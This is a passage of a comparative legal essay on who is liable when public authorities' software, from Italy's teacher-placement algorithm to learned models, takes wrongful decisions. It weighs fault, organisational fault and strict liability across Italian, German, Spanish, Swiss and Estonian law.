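# Liability of public authorities for automated decisions they cannot control

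## Who answers for harm done by the state, and how software takes its decisions

Public authorities, meaning the ministries, agencies and councils that hold legal powers, use software to award benefits, fill posts and issue demands for payment. When the software gets a case wrong, the loss may fall on the person affected, the authority, the official in whose name the decision was issued, or the firm that supplied the program. The law of public liability determines who bears it. Most of its rules rest on the assumption that a human made the decision, so they are hard to apply to automated decisions, meaning those whose content is produced by software, whether or not a human signs them.

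On 10 February 2023 a labour judge in Rome ordered Italy's education ministry to pay a teacher €21,124.79 because the ministry's software had passed her over for a job. According to the Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 1463/2023* (2023), Italian schools fill many vacancies with supply teachers from provincial rankings. Each teacher lists up to 150 preferences for schools and types of contract, and a program that the ministry wrote and runs itself matches teachers to posts in successive rounds. The claimant, who taught mathematics and science to younger secondary pupils, ranked 259th with 123 points.

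The ministry had reserved her first-choice post for the winner of a recruitment competition, and she received nothing in the round of 9 September 2022. Five days later the school hired her for that same post on a provisional contract, until the rightful holder arrived. The competition then ran late and the ministry released the post. On 5 December the software assigned it to a teacher ranked 2,039th, with 54 points.

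When new posts came up, the program resumed from the last teacher appointed in the previous round instead of returning to the top of the ranking. It therefore skipped everyone above that point who was still waiting because nothing on their list had been free. The judge held that the rules required a fresh start from the top each time. The ministry raised only a procedural objection, that the claimant had not notified the other teachers affected, and did not dispute the facts or the sums. The claimant won nine months' pay with the related extras, plus the 12 ranking points that a year's service would have earned her.

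The program may have done what the ministry's order told it to do, although the claimant called the result a sort of error by the algorithm. The order, which the Tribunale di Roma's *Sentenza n. 12479/2024* (2024) reproduces, sends later vacancies to candidates ranked after the last one the procedure has dealt with. In that second case, an art history teacher with 42 points had lost posts to colleagues with 6 and 5, and the school office told her that the system had recorded her as having renounced. She won €13,301.23. Navilli (2025), in *The assignment of positions in the provincial rankings for substitutions*, sided with the ministry, arguing that the algorithm's procedure complied with the order.

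Italy's highest civil court ruled against the ministry on this point in June 2026. According to the Corte di Cassazione's *Sentenza n. 18156/2026* (2026), a teacher who leaves a school off her list gives up only that school and keeps her place in the queue for the posts she did request. The ministry had argued on efficiency grounds, as Serra (2026) reports in *Sulle conseguenze della mancata indicazione dell'aspirante alla supplenza*, that reopening the ranking at every round would set off endless chains of reassignment and paralyse the start of the school year. The court rejected this argument because a computerised procedure can find the right teacher for each new vacancy automatically and with little effort.

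So people misread a rule, and the software repeated their mistake at scale. The question of control is therefore easy in the Rome case, but the judgment leaves the basis of liability open. The judge remarked that the ministry had not proved that it followed the rules, then calculated the pay without discussing fault. Rivellini (2023), in *L'errore dell'algoritmo obbliga la pubblica amministrazione a risarcire il danno*, points out that it is unclear whether the ministry was liable regardless of fault or because it had failed to prove that it was not at fault. He attributes this partly to labour procedure, which is hard on defendants who need to bring evidence. The difference hardly matters for a program this simple, but it would have mattered a great deal if the ministry had been able to show that nobody could have foreseen the error.

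### Undoing a decision and paying for it

A person wronged by a public authority can seek two remedies in court, annulment and damages. Annulment cancels the unlawful decision, and the authority must usually decide again. Damages compensate the person with money for what they lost but leave the decision in place.

When a court considers annulment, it examines only the decision, not whether anyone was careless. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a 2026 comparison of national legal systems, finds that nearly all of them treat an automated refusal without reasons as unlawful and open to annulment. Damages also require a loss, a causal link between the decision and that loss, and in many systems fault. A court can therefore annul a refusal without compensating the claimant for the months between the refusal and the annulment.

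Private law governs the employment of Italian teachers, so the Rome dispute went to a labour court, and the judge had no administrative act to annul in the strict sense. The nearest equivalent was an order to give the claimant the post and end the other teacher's contract. She initially asked for this but later dropped the request, which meant she did not have to bring the other teacher into the case. She still sought a declaration of her right and compensation.

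By the time a court rules, the claimant often has no such choice. In the dispute that led to the 2026 ruling, over a post in the province of Chieti, the school year had ended before the trial court decided. The court could no longer assign the teacher to a post, so it awarded compensation based on the ranking points the teacher had missed. Courts will regularly rule too late to reassign posts that software fills in early September, which is one reason the debate about automated decisions keeps returning to compensation.

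Article 28 of the Italian Constitution makes officials and employees directly liable for acts that violate rights, and it extends their civil liability to the state and other public bodies, so a claimant can sue either. An official here is the person who exercises the authority's power or whose name is on the decision. Claimants generally prefer to sue the authority because it can pay. The authority may then have recourse, which is a claim to recover the money from the official or a supplier. Cavallo Perin (2024) notes in *La responsabilità della pubblica amministrazione al tempo dell'intelligenza artificiale* that the provision is unusual because the Constitution gives people no comparable protection against private organisations.

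The verb "extends" is hard to apply when software takes the decision, because it suggests that a person did something wrong and that the authority answers alongside them. In Rome, no person had picked the teacher with 54 points. The judge still ruled against the ministry without looking for an individual behind the choice, and nobody seems to have thought this odd. According to Ferrari Zumbini, legal systems broadly agree that an automated decision remains the decision of the authority that uses the software. Whether the authority must also pay compensation depends on what kind of liability applies.

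### Liability with fault and without it

Under fault liability, the authority pays damages only if someone acted with intent or without due care. Article 2043 of the Civil Code makes this the ordinary rule in Italian law for wrongs between strangers, and the courts also apply it to unlawful administrative decisions. In Rivellini's example, the rule might have helped the ministry in Rome, which could have tried to show that it did not know of the defect.

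Under strict liability, the authority cannot avoid paying by showing that no one was at fault. European procurement law already works this way. Cavallo Perin cites a 2004 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a Portuguese law that made claimants prove intent or fault, and a 2010 judgment in which it gave fault no role in claims over breaches of the tendering rules.

Much of the practice falls between these two, and depends on who has to prove what. As Cavallo Perin describes the case law of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, the unlawfulness of a decision is a sign of fault but does not establish it alone. It must be weighed with other signs, such as how clear the rules were, how simple the facts were and how little discretion the authority had. Once the claimant has shown that the decision was unlawful, the authority must prove that it was not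 to blame. Article 1218 of the Code similarly requires a party that breaches an existing obligation, such as a contract, to show that the failure to perform was not attributable to it. If the Rome judgment rests on fault at all, it rests on a presumption of this sort that the ministry never tried to rebut.

Organisational fault, *colpa d'apparato* in Italian, is fault in how an authority as a whole was run. The claimant does not have to name a careless individual. It is enough that the body worked badly, for instance because it put a program into service without checking what happened in the second round. In the Rome case, the ministry had some warning. In April 2022, shortly before it issued its order, its advisory council on schools, the CSPI (2022), asked for the software behind the rankings and appointments to include functions for making corrections, to prevent litigation. For Cavallo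 Perin, organisation matters a great deal to liability. In his view, artificial intelligence lets an authority learn which kinds of conduct cause harm and how often, and the authority has a duty to assess and manage those risks.

An authority is not at fault if it proves excusable error, meaning a mistake that a careful body could have made, for example because the law was unclear or the facts were complex. The ministry would have had an argument for this on the supply-teacher rule, at least after the event. Courts in Venice, Asti and Messina and the Court of Appeal of Rome accepted its reading, while courts in Turin and Catanzaro rejected it. The appeal court that referred the question to the Cassation spoke of serious difficulties of interpretation. But the Cassation found the wording unequivocal on the main point, that leaving a school off the list gives up only that school. It is also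 hard to sympathise with a claim that the order was unclear, because the ministry drafted it.

All of these definitions depend on whether people were careless. An excusable error about what a rule means is an error by whoever drafted the rule or turned it into code. None of the definitions covers cases where everyone involved was careful and the software still went wrong in a way nobody could have foreseen. How realistic that situation is depends on the software.

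### How software takes a decision

*Decisione pubblica e responsabilità dell'amministrazione nella società dell'algoritmo* (Cavallaro and Smorto, 2019) uses the definition of an algorithm as a finite, ordered sequence of clear instructions for solving a given problem. A program translates those instructions into commands for a computer. The definition fits the ministry's software well but newer systems less well. This difference is directly relevant to controllability, which is how far people in the authority can foresee, understand, stop and correct the software's decisions.

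With fixed rules, people write down in advance what should follow from what. An official with the ranking and the preference lists could have worked out in an afternoon that the December round would skip the claimant. If a result surprises someone, a programmer can find the line of code responsible. The authority can also correct the fault for everyone at once by changing the rule. The ministry began to do this, and the draft order that the CSPI (2025) reviewed in December 2025 lets teachers who received nothing in their own round take part in later ones. The authority therefore keeps all four elements of control, at least in principle. But often no one looks at the individual case, and rules that seem sensible one by one can combine badly, as the early closing of the queue did with the late release of a reserved post. The error then affects everyone in the same position. La Tecnica della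 Scuola's *Perde la cattedra a causa dell'algoritmo e va a lavorare al supermercato* reports an award of €24,000 to another teacher who lost a post this way and went to work in a supermarket.

A learned model derives its decision rule from past cases, rather than having developers write it. Developers supply the cases, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numerical values until the model's outputs match them closely enough. The model then applies the resulting pattern to new people. Cavallaro and Smorto observe that even the person who gave such a system its instructions may be unable to retrace how it reached a result. The authority therefore loses foresight and understanding, to a degree that varies with the model. It can still switch the system off, but it can correct it only indirectly, by retraining it or changing its data, and must then test whether the change had the intended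 effect.

Ferrari Zumbini describes how learned models reverse the order of legal reasoning. In a traditional decision, the authority applies a rule to the facts to reach a conclusion. With a learned model, it has the conclusion first and must reconstruct the grounds from logs and tests. Some errors also come to light only across many cases. Her example is the Dutch child benefits affair, in which a system wrongly flagged thousands of families for fraud. The disproportionate effect on foreigners emerged from the overall pattern of decisions, and a clerk who carefully checked any one file might have found nothing unusual.

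The second question about a system is whether an official reviews its output before it takes effect. Under full automation nobody does, so the authority cannot stop a particular decision before it does harm and can correct it only later, usually after a complaint. With decision support, the software supplies a score, a draft or a recommendation, and an official decides. The official has the formal power to stop or correct each decision, but how far they can use it depends on whether they have the time, information and confidence to disagree with the software. A signature alone proves little. Austria requires an authorised person to approve and sign written decisions, including those generated by software, and Ferrari Zumbini calls such a signature "merely formal", though it does identify somebody as responsible. She would sort decisions into human, automated and hybrid ones, which is probably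 closer to how offices work than a division into two categories.

Sometimes the law that the software applies fully determines the result. Given the ranking, the preferences and the vacancies, only one teacher was entitled to the post in Rome. An outsider can recalculate such a decision and tell whether it is wrong, so it can be corrected even if nobody understands how the program works. The loss is also easy to value, as in the Rome case, where the judge knew exactly which job the claimant should have had.

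Other decisions leave officials discretion to choose, from several lawful outcomes, the one that fits the case. One example is whether to grant a commercial licence in the public interest. If software takes such a decision, the judgement is made by the people who designed the system and chose its criteria, before they had seen any applicant. The authority can no longer respond to what is particular about a case. It also has no fixed answer against which to check the output, so errors are harder to recognise. Since 2017, Germany has permitted fully automated decisions only where no discretion is involved. In Italy, the Council of State has set conditions for such software in disputes over earlier assignments of teachers.

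The ministry's program combined these features. It used fixed rules, ran without a human decision-maker and applied a rule with one right answer. It was about as controllable as a fully automated system can be, so a plea that nobody could have supervised it would have been unconvincing.

### The question and four answers to it

Suppose instead that the ministry had used a learned model to rank teachers by their predicted suitability. The model places them overnight, no official looks at the results, and afterwards neither the ministry nor its supplier can explain why one teacher lost to another. The teacher who should have had the job loses the same nine months' pay. Should the ministry still compensate her when no official could have supervised the decision? If responsibility does require control, how much is needed, and must the ministry have it at the moment of the decision, or is earlier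 control enough? Courts and scholars have defended four positions. The first is that an authority is liable only for what it can control. The second is that it is always liable for the software it uses. The third bases liability on the choices people made when they selected, designed, tested and deployed the system. The fourth is that an authority may not use software it cannot control.

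## The view that liability ends where control ends

Suppose the ministry had placed its teachers with a learned model that nobody could explain. Its lawyers could argue that it owed the losing candidate nothing:

1. People are at fault for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it might happen.
2. The official responsible for the placements could neither foresee what the model would do in this case nor check the result before it took effect.
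3. A ministry acts only through its officials, so it is at fault only if one of them is.
4. A ministry owes damages only if it was at fault.
5. Nobody was at fault, so the ministry owes no damages.

No scholar seems to defend this as a good result. In the Italian literature it appears mostly as a warning. *La decisione amministrativa automatizzata* (Previti 2020), a doctoral thesis from the University of Milan, quotes the administrative lawyer Alfonso Masucci, who wrote that applying the ordinary fault rule to decisions made by computer ends up excluding the authority's duty to compensate. Masucci took this as a reason to change the rule. Previti comes closest to stating the argument as current law. He writes in a footnote that if the harm came from a calculation error no human could have foreseen, the authority could plead excusable error and avoid paying anything. The argument is therefore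 best read as what fault rules imply when courts apply them strictly.

Rivellini similarly thinks that in the Rome case, ordinary fault rules would have let the ministry show that it did not know of the defect. He does not recommend this approach but lists it among several models, including strict liability for the user, liability for the supplier and even legal personality for the algorithm. Ignorance alone would not have been enough to avoid liability, because negligence also covers what a careful body would have found out. Testing the second round on invented data would have shown what happened to the teachers still waiting.

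### Blame, control and knowledge

The first premise matches how people ordinarily assign blame. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) explain that, traditionally, a person must be able to communicate, act autonomously and judge to be called responsible. Acting autonomously includes being aware of the consequences and having some influence over them. When a program issues a refusal overnight and prints an official's name on it, the official does not know about the refusal and has no influence over it.

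The Roman law maxim that nobody is bound to do the impossible also supports this view. An official who could not have prevented an error could not have fulfilled a duty to prevent it. Personal liability may also be unfair in practice. Italian claimants can sue officials personally, so an official named on a decision could risk their savings on an output they could not check. That would give officials good reason to avoid useful software. The University of Würzburg's *Subproject 3*, a research project on state liability and automation, considers whether errors by AI tools will free individual administrators from personal liability.

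The philosopher Andreas Matthias developed this intuition into a general problem in a 2004 article, "The Responsibility Gap". He argued that the manufacturer of a conventional machine is responsible for defects because it determined how the machine would behave, and the operator is responsible for misuse because the machine works as the manual describes. Neither reason holds for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory, because its behaviour comes to depend on what it encounters in use, and neither manufacturer nor operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that nobody could justly be held responsible for what such a machine does, and that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap in responsibility.

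In a 2017 resolution cited by Previti, the European Parliament said that the traditional rules would not determine who must pay for damage caused by a robot that makes autonomous decisions. Parliament also rejected the idea that the robot itself could be liable under existing law, so someone has to trace the damage to a human.

Matthias's argument is strongest for systems that keep changing during use. It is weaker for a model that an authority trains once and does not change, because staff can test the model before using it. They may still be unable to explain its outputs, but they can measure how often it is wrong.

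One reply to Matthias is that responsibility involves more than blame. Coeckelbergh and Loh start from an older meaning of the word, being answerable for something. On the traditional account, they write, someone answers for a matter, before an authority such as a court, towards a person affected, and under certain norms. They think writers on responsibility have underrated the person affected, who is the reason the question arises. In their example, a thief has to answer for a stolen book because somebody has lost it. They also hold that responsibility comes in degrees because the capacities needed for it do.

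On this view, the teacher can demand an explanation from the ministry because she lost her job through a decision issued in its name, even if nobody deserves blame for the model's output. A duty to explain does not establish a duty to compensate her, but it does show that the absence of blame leaves open what the ministry owes her. Coeckelbergh and Loh would go further, because they doubt that small changes to the traditional concept of responsibility can close the gaps that automation opens. They want to rebuild the concept around the relation between the people involved.

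The maxim about impossible duties rules out a duty to prevent an error that nobody could have prevented, so it is a good reason not to blame the official. But the ministry can still pay for the error afterwards, and can easily afford €21,000, so the maxim does not exempt it from having to pay.

### What the official could foresee and check

The second premise is plausible for a learned model working at scale. The official sees a list of placements and cannot tell which of them a better model would have made differently. Checking every one by hand would take as long as making the placements without software. According to Previti, Masucci thought that automation exists to make checking individual cases unnecessary. He would ask an authority to supervise how its staff use the software, but would not require it to verify what the programmers deliver or to monitor the procedure constantly.

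Previti describes a line of judgments by the Italian Council of State from 1999 to 2004 that required the official in charge of a procedure to check its results. The official had to look for errors in the program and confirm that the legal conditions for the decision were met. A 1998 judgment held instead that the rules on the official in charge did not apply once an authority had automated the procedure, but this remained the minority view. The duty to check suits simple programs, but it would be hard to perform with a model that predicts which teacher will suit a school, so courts could require a check that officials cannot carry out.

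German law tries to prevent authorities from losing control of their decisions. As Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) explain in *Germany*, the general law on administrative procedure bars full automation of discretionary decisions and requires a specific legal provision before an authority may fully automate any other decision. Some scholars read these limits as confining full automation to cases that computers handle easily and courts can review completely. Authorities have barely used fully automated systems so far. Decision support is much more common and the law restricts it little, although officials may come to accept its recommendations uncritically. How much control an authority keeps when it uses decision support depends on how real a chance the official has to disagree.

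Even for an opaque model, the premise is true only of individual outputs. Nobody could have predicted that a particular teacher would lose a post to a particular colleague, but the ministry could have predicted that a model which fits its past cases imperfectly would misplace some teachers, and with testing it could have estimated how many. Negligence usually depends on whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Nobody would excuse a council for leaving a hole in a cycle path because it did not know which cyclist would fall in.

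Masucci's own view of computers supports this objection. He called the computerisation of public powers a risky activity, more likely than ordinary administration to produce mishaps that people can hardly control. An authority that knows this before switching the system on can foresee errors in general, though not each one. The authority also chose its inability to check when it decided to automate, and those who base liability on earlier choices emphasise this.

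In the remaining cases, which are fewer, competent testing would not have revealed the error. The official was then probably not at fault. Whether the authority also escapes liability depends on how the law ties its liability to the official's fault.

### Traffic lights in Nuremberg

German law connects them closely. Under section 839 of the Civil Code, an official who intentionally or negligently breaches a duty owed to another person must compensate that person. Article 34 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, transfers this liability to the state or other public body that the official serves. Because the liability arises first with the official, the public body is not liable under these rules if the official was not at fault. The third premise therefore comes close to describing how the German rules work.

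In ordinary cases the arrangement helps claimants because they can sue a solvent public body. In *BeckRS 2025, 3212* (2025), a Bavarian court held a municipality liable under these two provisions because its employees had failed to secure dangerous spots on a cycle path. Claimants are worse off when a machine fails even though the employees have done their jobs.

On a Sunday morning in July 1963, a driver entered a busy junction in Nuremberg and hit a company car coming from his right. According to *BGHZ 54, 332* (1970), a decision of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, only he had a green light. The lamp on the right of the other driver's street was dark, and a building site hid the lamp on the left. After failing to recover his loss from the firm that owned the other car, he sued the city for 999 marks to cover repairs, his car's loss in value and the time he could not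 use it. The Bundesgerichtshof rejected his claim, as both lower courts had done.

The court first found no fault on the part of the city or its employees. The traffic rules required signs on both sides of a road only where necessary, and the building work had left just two lanes open, so city staff could reasonably think that drivers would notice a single lamp on the right. The installation had no safeguard against a failed red light, but both lower courts had found that it met the latest technical standards when the city put it up, and staff monitored whether the lights were working.

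Two details limit what the ruling proves about official fault. First, the judges asked what the responsible staff as a group could have thought and never identified a particular employee, so German courts can evidently apply the rule without naming anyone. Second, the judges did not decide whether anybody was to blame for the dark lamp itself, because the claimant had lost that point at first instance and had not appealed it. The ruling on fault therefore mainly concerns the hidden lamp and the lack of a visible second one.

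The driver also argued that the city owed compensation even without fault because it had created a danger. The Bundesgerichtshof replied that German law requires fault for damages unless a statute provides otherwise, as statutes do for motor vehicles and aircraft. It reasoned that Parliament must have known that traffic lights sometimes fail, yet had made no exception for them. If judges created one, its scope would remain uncertain through years of litigation. The court also rejected the driver's appeal to fairness.

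The Bundesgerichtshof took the same view in other cases. *BGHZ 12, 94* (1954), on a motorcyclist who had hit a telegraph pole lying across the road, had already confined the Federal Post's liability to particular statutory provisions. *BGHZ 55, 229* (1971), on a burst water main, repeated the reasoning of the traffic-light case that judges may not treat the dangers public bodies create as a general ground for damages.

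German courts also award compensation, without proof of fault, for some unlawful interferences with property that resemble expropriation. But the interference must affect the property directly. In the Bundesgerichtshof's view, the city had at most created a dangerous situation, which led to damage only in combination with other circumstances.

The outcome in Nuremberg comes closest in practice to the conclusion that no control means no compensation. The city had been careful, its equipment failed, and the driver paid for his own repairs. Not all of the reasoning carries over to software, though. The objection that the harm was indirect would have much less force for an automated refusal, which is itself the decision that harms the applicant, whereas an unlit lamp makes no decision. But this form of compensation protects property, and a job the applicant has not yet been given probably does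 not count.

The German arrangement also weakens the appeal to fairness for officials, because Article 34 moves the debt to the employer and so lets the state compensate injured people without putting the official's savings at risk. *Persönliche Haftung bei straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Anordnungen*, a legal opinion published by the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe, found no appreciable personal risk for road-traffic officials who take defensible decisions and document them properly. It identified only one recorded case in which staff of a road-traffic authority had faced a personal claim. The group campaigns for bolder traffic measures and has an interest in reassuring officials, but the finding fits the structure of the law.

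### Fault without a guilty official

The weakest premise is the third, that an authority is at fault only if one of its officials is. Italy's Court of Cassation abandoned it in judgment no. 500 of 1999. Until then, as Previti recounts, the civil courts had in practice given authorities immunity for most unlawful decisions. The court made damages available and based them on organisational fault. The claimant had to show that the authority had adopted or carried out the decision in breach of the rules of impartiality, correctness and good administration. That formula is vague, and Previti admits that it is hard to decipher.

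An organisation can be at fault even when none of its members is. Suppose one office in the ministry knows that reserved posts will come free in December, and another knows that the program never returns to a teacher it has already dealt with. Both offices follow their instructions carefully, but nobody has the job of putting the two facts together, and the program passes over the teachers still waiting. No individual was careless, yet a well-run ministry would have caught the problem. If liability required a careless individual, a ministry could improve its legal position by dividing knowledge among so many offices that nobody knew enough to be blamed.

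Outsourcing creates a similar incentive. According to Previti, the programmers are outside contractors in the great majority of cases. If only the fault of officials counted, an authority could reduce its liability by contracting out the work most likely to go wrong. Marongiu, whom Previti discusses, would attribute the harm to the authority whether the programmers or its own staff made the mistake. Previti also cites A.G. and G.R. Orofino, who want clear rules of attribution because public bodies might otherwise use computers to escape responsibility.

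The premise that an authority acts only through its officials also has a problem. An authority is usually said to act through its officials because the law treats their acts as its own. But if the model's placement also counts as the ministry's act, then the ministry acts through its software too. The ministry could deny that the placement was its act, but then it is hard to see what gave the rival teacher a right to the job. It can hardly rely on the decision to fill the post and then disown it to avoid liability.

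This does not by itself make the ministry liable, because a decision can belong to an authority without anyone being at fault. Liability for organisational fault still requires fault, which a claimant may find hard to prove when the ministry holds the evidence, even though Italian courts ease the burden with presumptions. There may be no organisational fault if the ministry chose its model sensibly, tested it well and monitored it closely, and the model still failed in a way that good practice would not have revealed.

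The ministry could then plead excusable error, the defence Previti has in mind, but it is less secure than his footnote suggests. In the judgments he quotes, the Council of State accepts only four grounds for it: unclear law, complex facts, conflicting court rulings and the parties' own conduct. These are difficulties an authority meets when it tries to decide a case correctly. A court would have to extend the defence to cover the failure of a tool, and it might well refuse because the authority chose the tool and benefited from the savings. But an authority that was careful throughout has a real argument for the defence, and fault rules alone give no certain answer to it.

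### Whether damages must depend on fault

The last premise, that damages require fault, is a rule of particular legal systems, and lawmakers can change it. In 1986, for example, Germany's Bundesgerichtshof awarded compensation for an accident in which traffic lights had shown green to crossing traffic at the same time, although nobody was at fault. The accident fell under section 39 of North Rhine-Westphalia's act on public-order authorities, which gives people compensation for loss caused by unlawful measures. The Bundesgerichtshof's *III ZR 333/13* (2015) confirms that this liability does not depend on fault, but does not extend it to an authority that correctly applies a statute which turns out to be unconstitutional.

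The two outcomes can be reconciled. In 1970 the court had refused to invent a form of liability that Parliament had not enacted, whereas in 1986 it had a statute to apply. The failures also differed. A green light is an instruction to proceed, and an authority cannot lawfully give it to two streams of crossing traffic at once. A dark lamp is harder to describe as a measure of any kind, because it conveys no instruction. An automated refusal of benefit resembles the conflicting green lights because the faulty output is itself an exercise of public power. The North Rhine-Westphalian statute is still not a general remedy for bad software, since it concerns public-order authorities and a benefits office is not one.

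The federal government had proposed a much broader rule in the late 1970s. Under its bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/2079*, the failure of a technical device would count as a breach of duty if a public body let the device exercise executive power independently in place of people. Traffic lights were the obvious example at the time, but the wording also describes automated decisions rather well. Because the failure itself would be the breach, it would not matter that no official was at fault.

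Germany's parliament passed the State Liability Act in June 1981. According to *BVerfGE 61, 149*, a decision of the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, the Act aimed to make public bodies directly and exclusively liable for the wrongs they commit, and under special conditions it covered the failure of technical devices. The court struck the Act down in 1982 because the division of powers between the federation and the states did not allow the federation to pass it. The court did not reject the idea that public bodies should pay for a machine's failure.

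Section 839, which requires fault, therefore remains the general rule. Pauli, in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Gefährdungshaftung im öffentlichen Recht*, argues that German public law needs a special strict-liability provision for artificial intelligence. Without one, a person harmed by software that officials chose, tested and monitored with care may be no better placed than the driver in Nuremberg, unless another statute covers the case.

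## The view that the authority always answers

After Italy's 2015 school reform, an algorithm used in the mass transfer of teachers sent some of them far from home although posts were free in the places they had asked for. Several Italian scholars would hold the ministry liable for such placements, even though nobody could have supervised them. Cavallaro and Smorto argue that the administration, not the software, must answer for the harm. They fear that automation would spread responsibility so widely that nobody would be held responsible.

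In a footnote, they explain that their sentence is about who is liable, whatever kind of liability applies. They also cite Council of State rulings that require fault and accept excusable error as a defence, so their claim is weaker than it sounds. "The authority always answers" can mean that the authority is always the right defendant and cannot claim that its program is liable instead, which hardly anyone disputes. It can also mean strict liability, where the authority must pay for every unlawful decision that causes loss, however careful its staff were, but that stronger claim needs separate arguments.

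### Whose decision it is

The law gives the ministry the power to fill teaching posts, and buying or writing a program does not transfer that power to anyone else. Del Vecchio and Bignoli (2022), in *Le responsabilità amministrative da algoritmo e Intelligenza Artificiale*, apply this reasoning to the work done before any decision. Whoever chooses the data for a system shapes its results, so in their view that choice is an exercise of public power, even when a supplier's engineers make it. They have no doubt that the authority using the algorithm is liable to the person harmed, and that a machine could not be liable instead, if only because it has no money.

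Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has granted benefits automatically since 2019 and refused them automatically since 2023. Nyman-Metcalf (2026) reports in *Estonia* that when people challenged automated decisions in court, Estonian authorities replied that automation is merely a means of exercising state power and does not create a separate institution. They were defending the decisions, but the same argument makes it harder for them to deny responsibility when someone seeks compensation.

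In December 2022 the Tallinn Administrative Court ruled on permissions to fell forest, in some of the many cases backed by a campaign group. The claimants argued that artificial intelligence could not exercise discretion and that no law allowed it to take such decisions. According to the Estonian part of *Case 1* (Zußner and Wang, 2026), the court held that a proposal from a computer program or artificial intelligence does not relieve the forestry authority of liability or of its duty to check that the decision is lawful and justified.

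These rulings support only the weaker claim. The authority had not used artificial intelligence. Its officials set the criteria for a partly automatic process and checked the results, so the court never had to apply its statement to a system that nobody could check. The claimants were also challenging the permissions, not seeking compensation.

In July 2023 the same court considered the placement of pupils in schools. According to Nyman-Metcalf, it reasoned that every IT system has someone who orders it and sets its parameters, and that whoever does so is responsible for their correctness. If the instructions are wrong, the result will be wrong and the authority must correct it. That reasoning would cover the Rome program, whose instructions were wrong, but would not obviously cover a model that failed despite sound instructions.

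### Why the authority should pay without fault

One argument for the stronger claim is that the authority benefits from automation. In a 2019 ruling on the teacher transfers, which Del Vecchio and Bignoli discuss, the Council of State approved algorithms for repetitive procedures because they save time and avoid officials' carelessness. Schools and taxpayers gain from this every year, while a small number of teachers are harmed by the errors.

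*Decisione amministrativa automatizzata tra tutela dei diritti fondamentali ed etica degli algoritmi*, a doctoral thesis by Cibella (2025), builds on this. Like Masucci, Cibella regards automation as risky, and concludes that an authority that knowingly takes on the risk should answer for all the legal consequences. She finds strict liability more reasonable than either joint liability for everyone involved in the system or legal personality for the machine.

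The authority can also spread the loss. The Rome award equalled nine months of the teacher's income, but divided among Italy's roughly 42 million taxpayers it comes to about a twentieth of a cent each. Cavallo Perin thinks liability law in general has moved towards spreading losses. He writes that people who cause damage no longer pay for it themselves. In his view, the law now mainly serves to compensate the injured and distribute the cost among everybody, or among those who take a risk or enjoy an advantage, as drivers do through motor insurance.

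Cavallo Perin's version of this view would not always give the injured person full compensation. He thinks that fixed tables of damages may come into use for standard activities, with ceilings for those still experimental, and the injured person would bear any loss above the limit. Spreading the loss is therefore a reason for the authority to pay something, but it does not determine the amount.

Another argument is the difficulty of proof for the injured person, whose task Del Vecchio and Bignoli describe as a *probatio diabolica*, a proof that is practically impossible. Access to the source code does not solve the problem if the code cannot show why a learned model produced a particular result.

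The difficulty of proof does not quite justify strict liability, because a presumption of fault, of the kind Italian courts already use, would also stop the authority from winning merely because the claimant lacks evidence. If the authority cannot reconstruct what happened either, it will often fail to disprove fault, and the two rules lead to the same result. When the authority can prove that it took every reasonable precaution, only strict liability makes it pay. That outcome must be justified by the benefit the authority receives and its ability to spread the loss.

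### Spain and Switzerland

Spain has one of the broadest liability rules in Europe. Article 32 of Law 40/2015 gives people a right to compensation from public authorities for any injury to their property or rights that results from the "normal or abnormal" functioning of public services. Because this includes normal functioning, the claimant does not have to show that the service was run badly. She must show that it caused her damage, and that the damage is real, measurable in money, and confined to her or an identifiable group.

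The authority is not liable if force majeure caused the damage, meaning an irresistible outside event such as an earthquake, or if the law requires the claimant to bear the loss, as it requires people to pay taxes. Article 32 provides that the annulment of a decision does not automatically entitle anyone to compensation. Spanish courts have often applied the second exception to annulled decisions, holding that people must bear the loss if the authority used its discretion within reasonable limits. The authority's conduct can therefore still affect liability, although it is formally irrelevant under the rule.

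Article 34 contains an exception that could matter even more for software. Authorities do not have to compensate damage from facts or circumstances that nobody could have foreseen or avoided, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An authority could invoke this when a learned model fails in a way that no expert could have predicted. It would have to show that the knowledge did not exist anywhere, not just that its own staff lacked it. A claimant could reply, as she could under fault rules, that errors in general were foreseeable. But if a court accepted the defence, she would get no compensation under Spain's strict liability regime in the situation where she most needs it.

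Under Article 3 of Switzerland's federal liability act of 1958, the Confederation is liable for damage that an official unlawfully causes to others in the course of official duties, whether or not the official was at fault. The claimant must prove the official's act, its unlawfulness, the damage and the causal link, and cannot sue the official personally. Because the article requires that an official cause the damage, a claimant in a fully automated case would have to trace the output to the people who put the program into service.

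Unlawfulness is hard to prove. If the loss is purely financial, the authority must have broken a rule that exists to protect people against that kind of loss. If a formal decision caused the damage, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court also requires the breach of a duty essential to the office, and an ordinary mistake of law is not enough. In a liability case, Article 12 also prevents courts from re-examining a final decision. Someone who misses the deadline to appeal against an automated refusal therefore usually loses the claim for damages as well.

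### Dangerous activities and things in custody

Italy has no general statute of this kind for public authorities, so scholars turn to Civil Code rules that apply to everyone. Article 2050 covers damage caused in the course of an activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. The claimant must prove the dangerous activity, the damage and the link between them. The defendant is liable unless it proves that it took all suitable measures to avoid the damage.

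Filling teaching posts is not obviously dangerous in this sense. Cibella sees no reason to exclude the use of artificial intelligence in administrative decisions from dangerous activities, because judges can find an activity dangerous on the facts even if no statute classifies it that way. Del Vecchio and Bignoli point to the European Commission's 2021 proposal for regulating artificial intelligence, which sorted systems by level of risk. They are mainly concerned with the liability of the people who build and train the systems.

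But the EU's classification could also work against claimants. Zußner and Wang discuss a hypothetical case in which an online platform refuses a restaurant owner a €5,000 bonus without explanation. Leonardo Parona, who covers EU law in that discussion, doubts that such a program would count as high-risk under the AI Act, the regulation that grew out of the proposal. If danger depended on these categories, much of the software authorities use every day would fall outside Article 2050.

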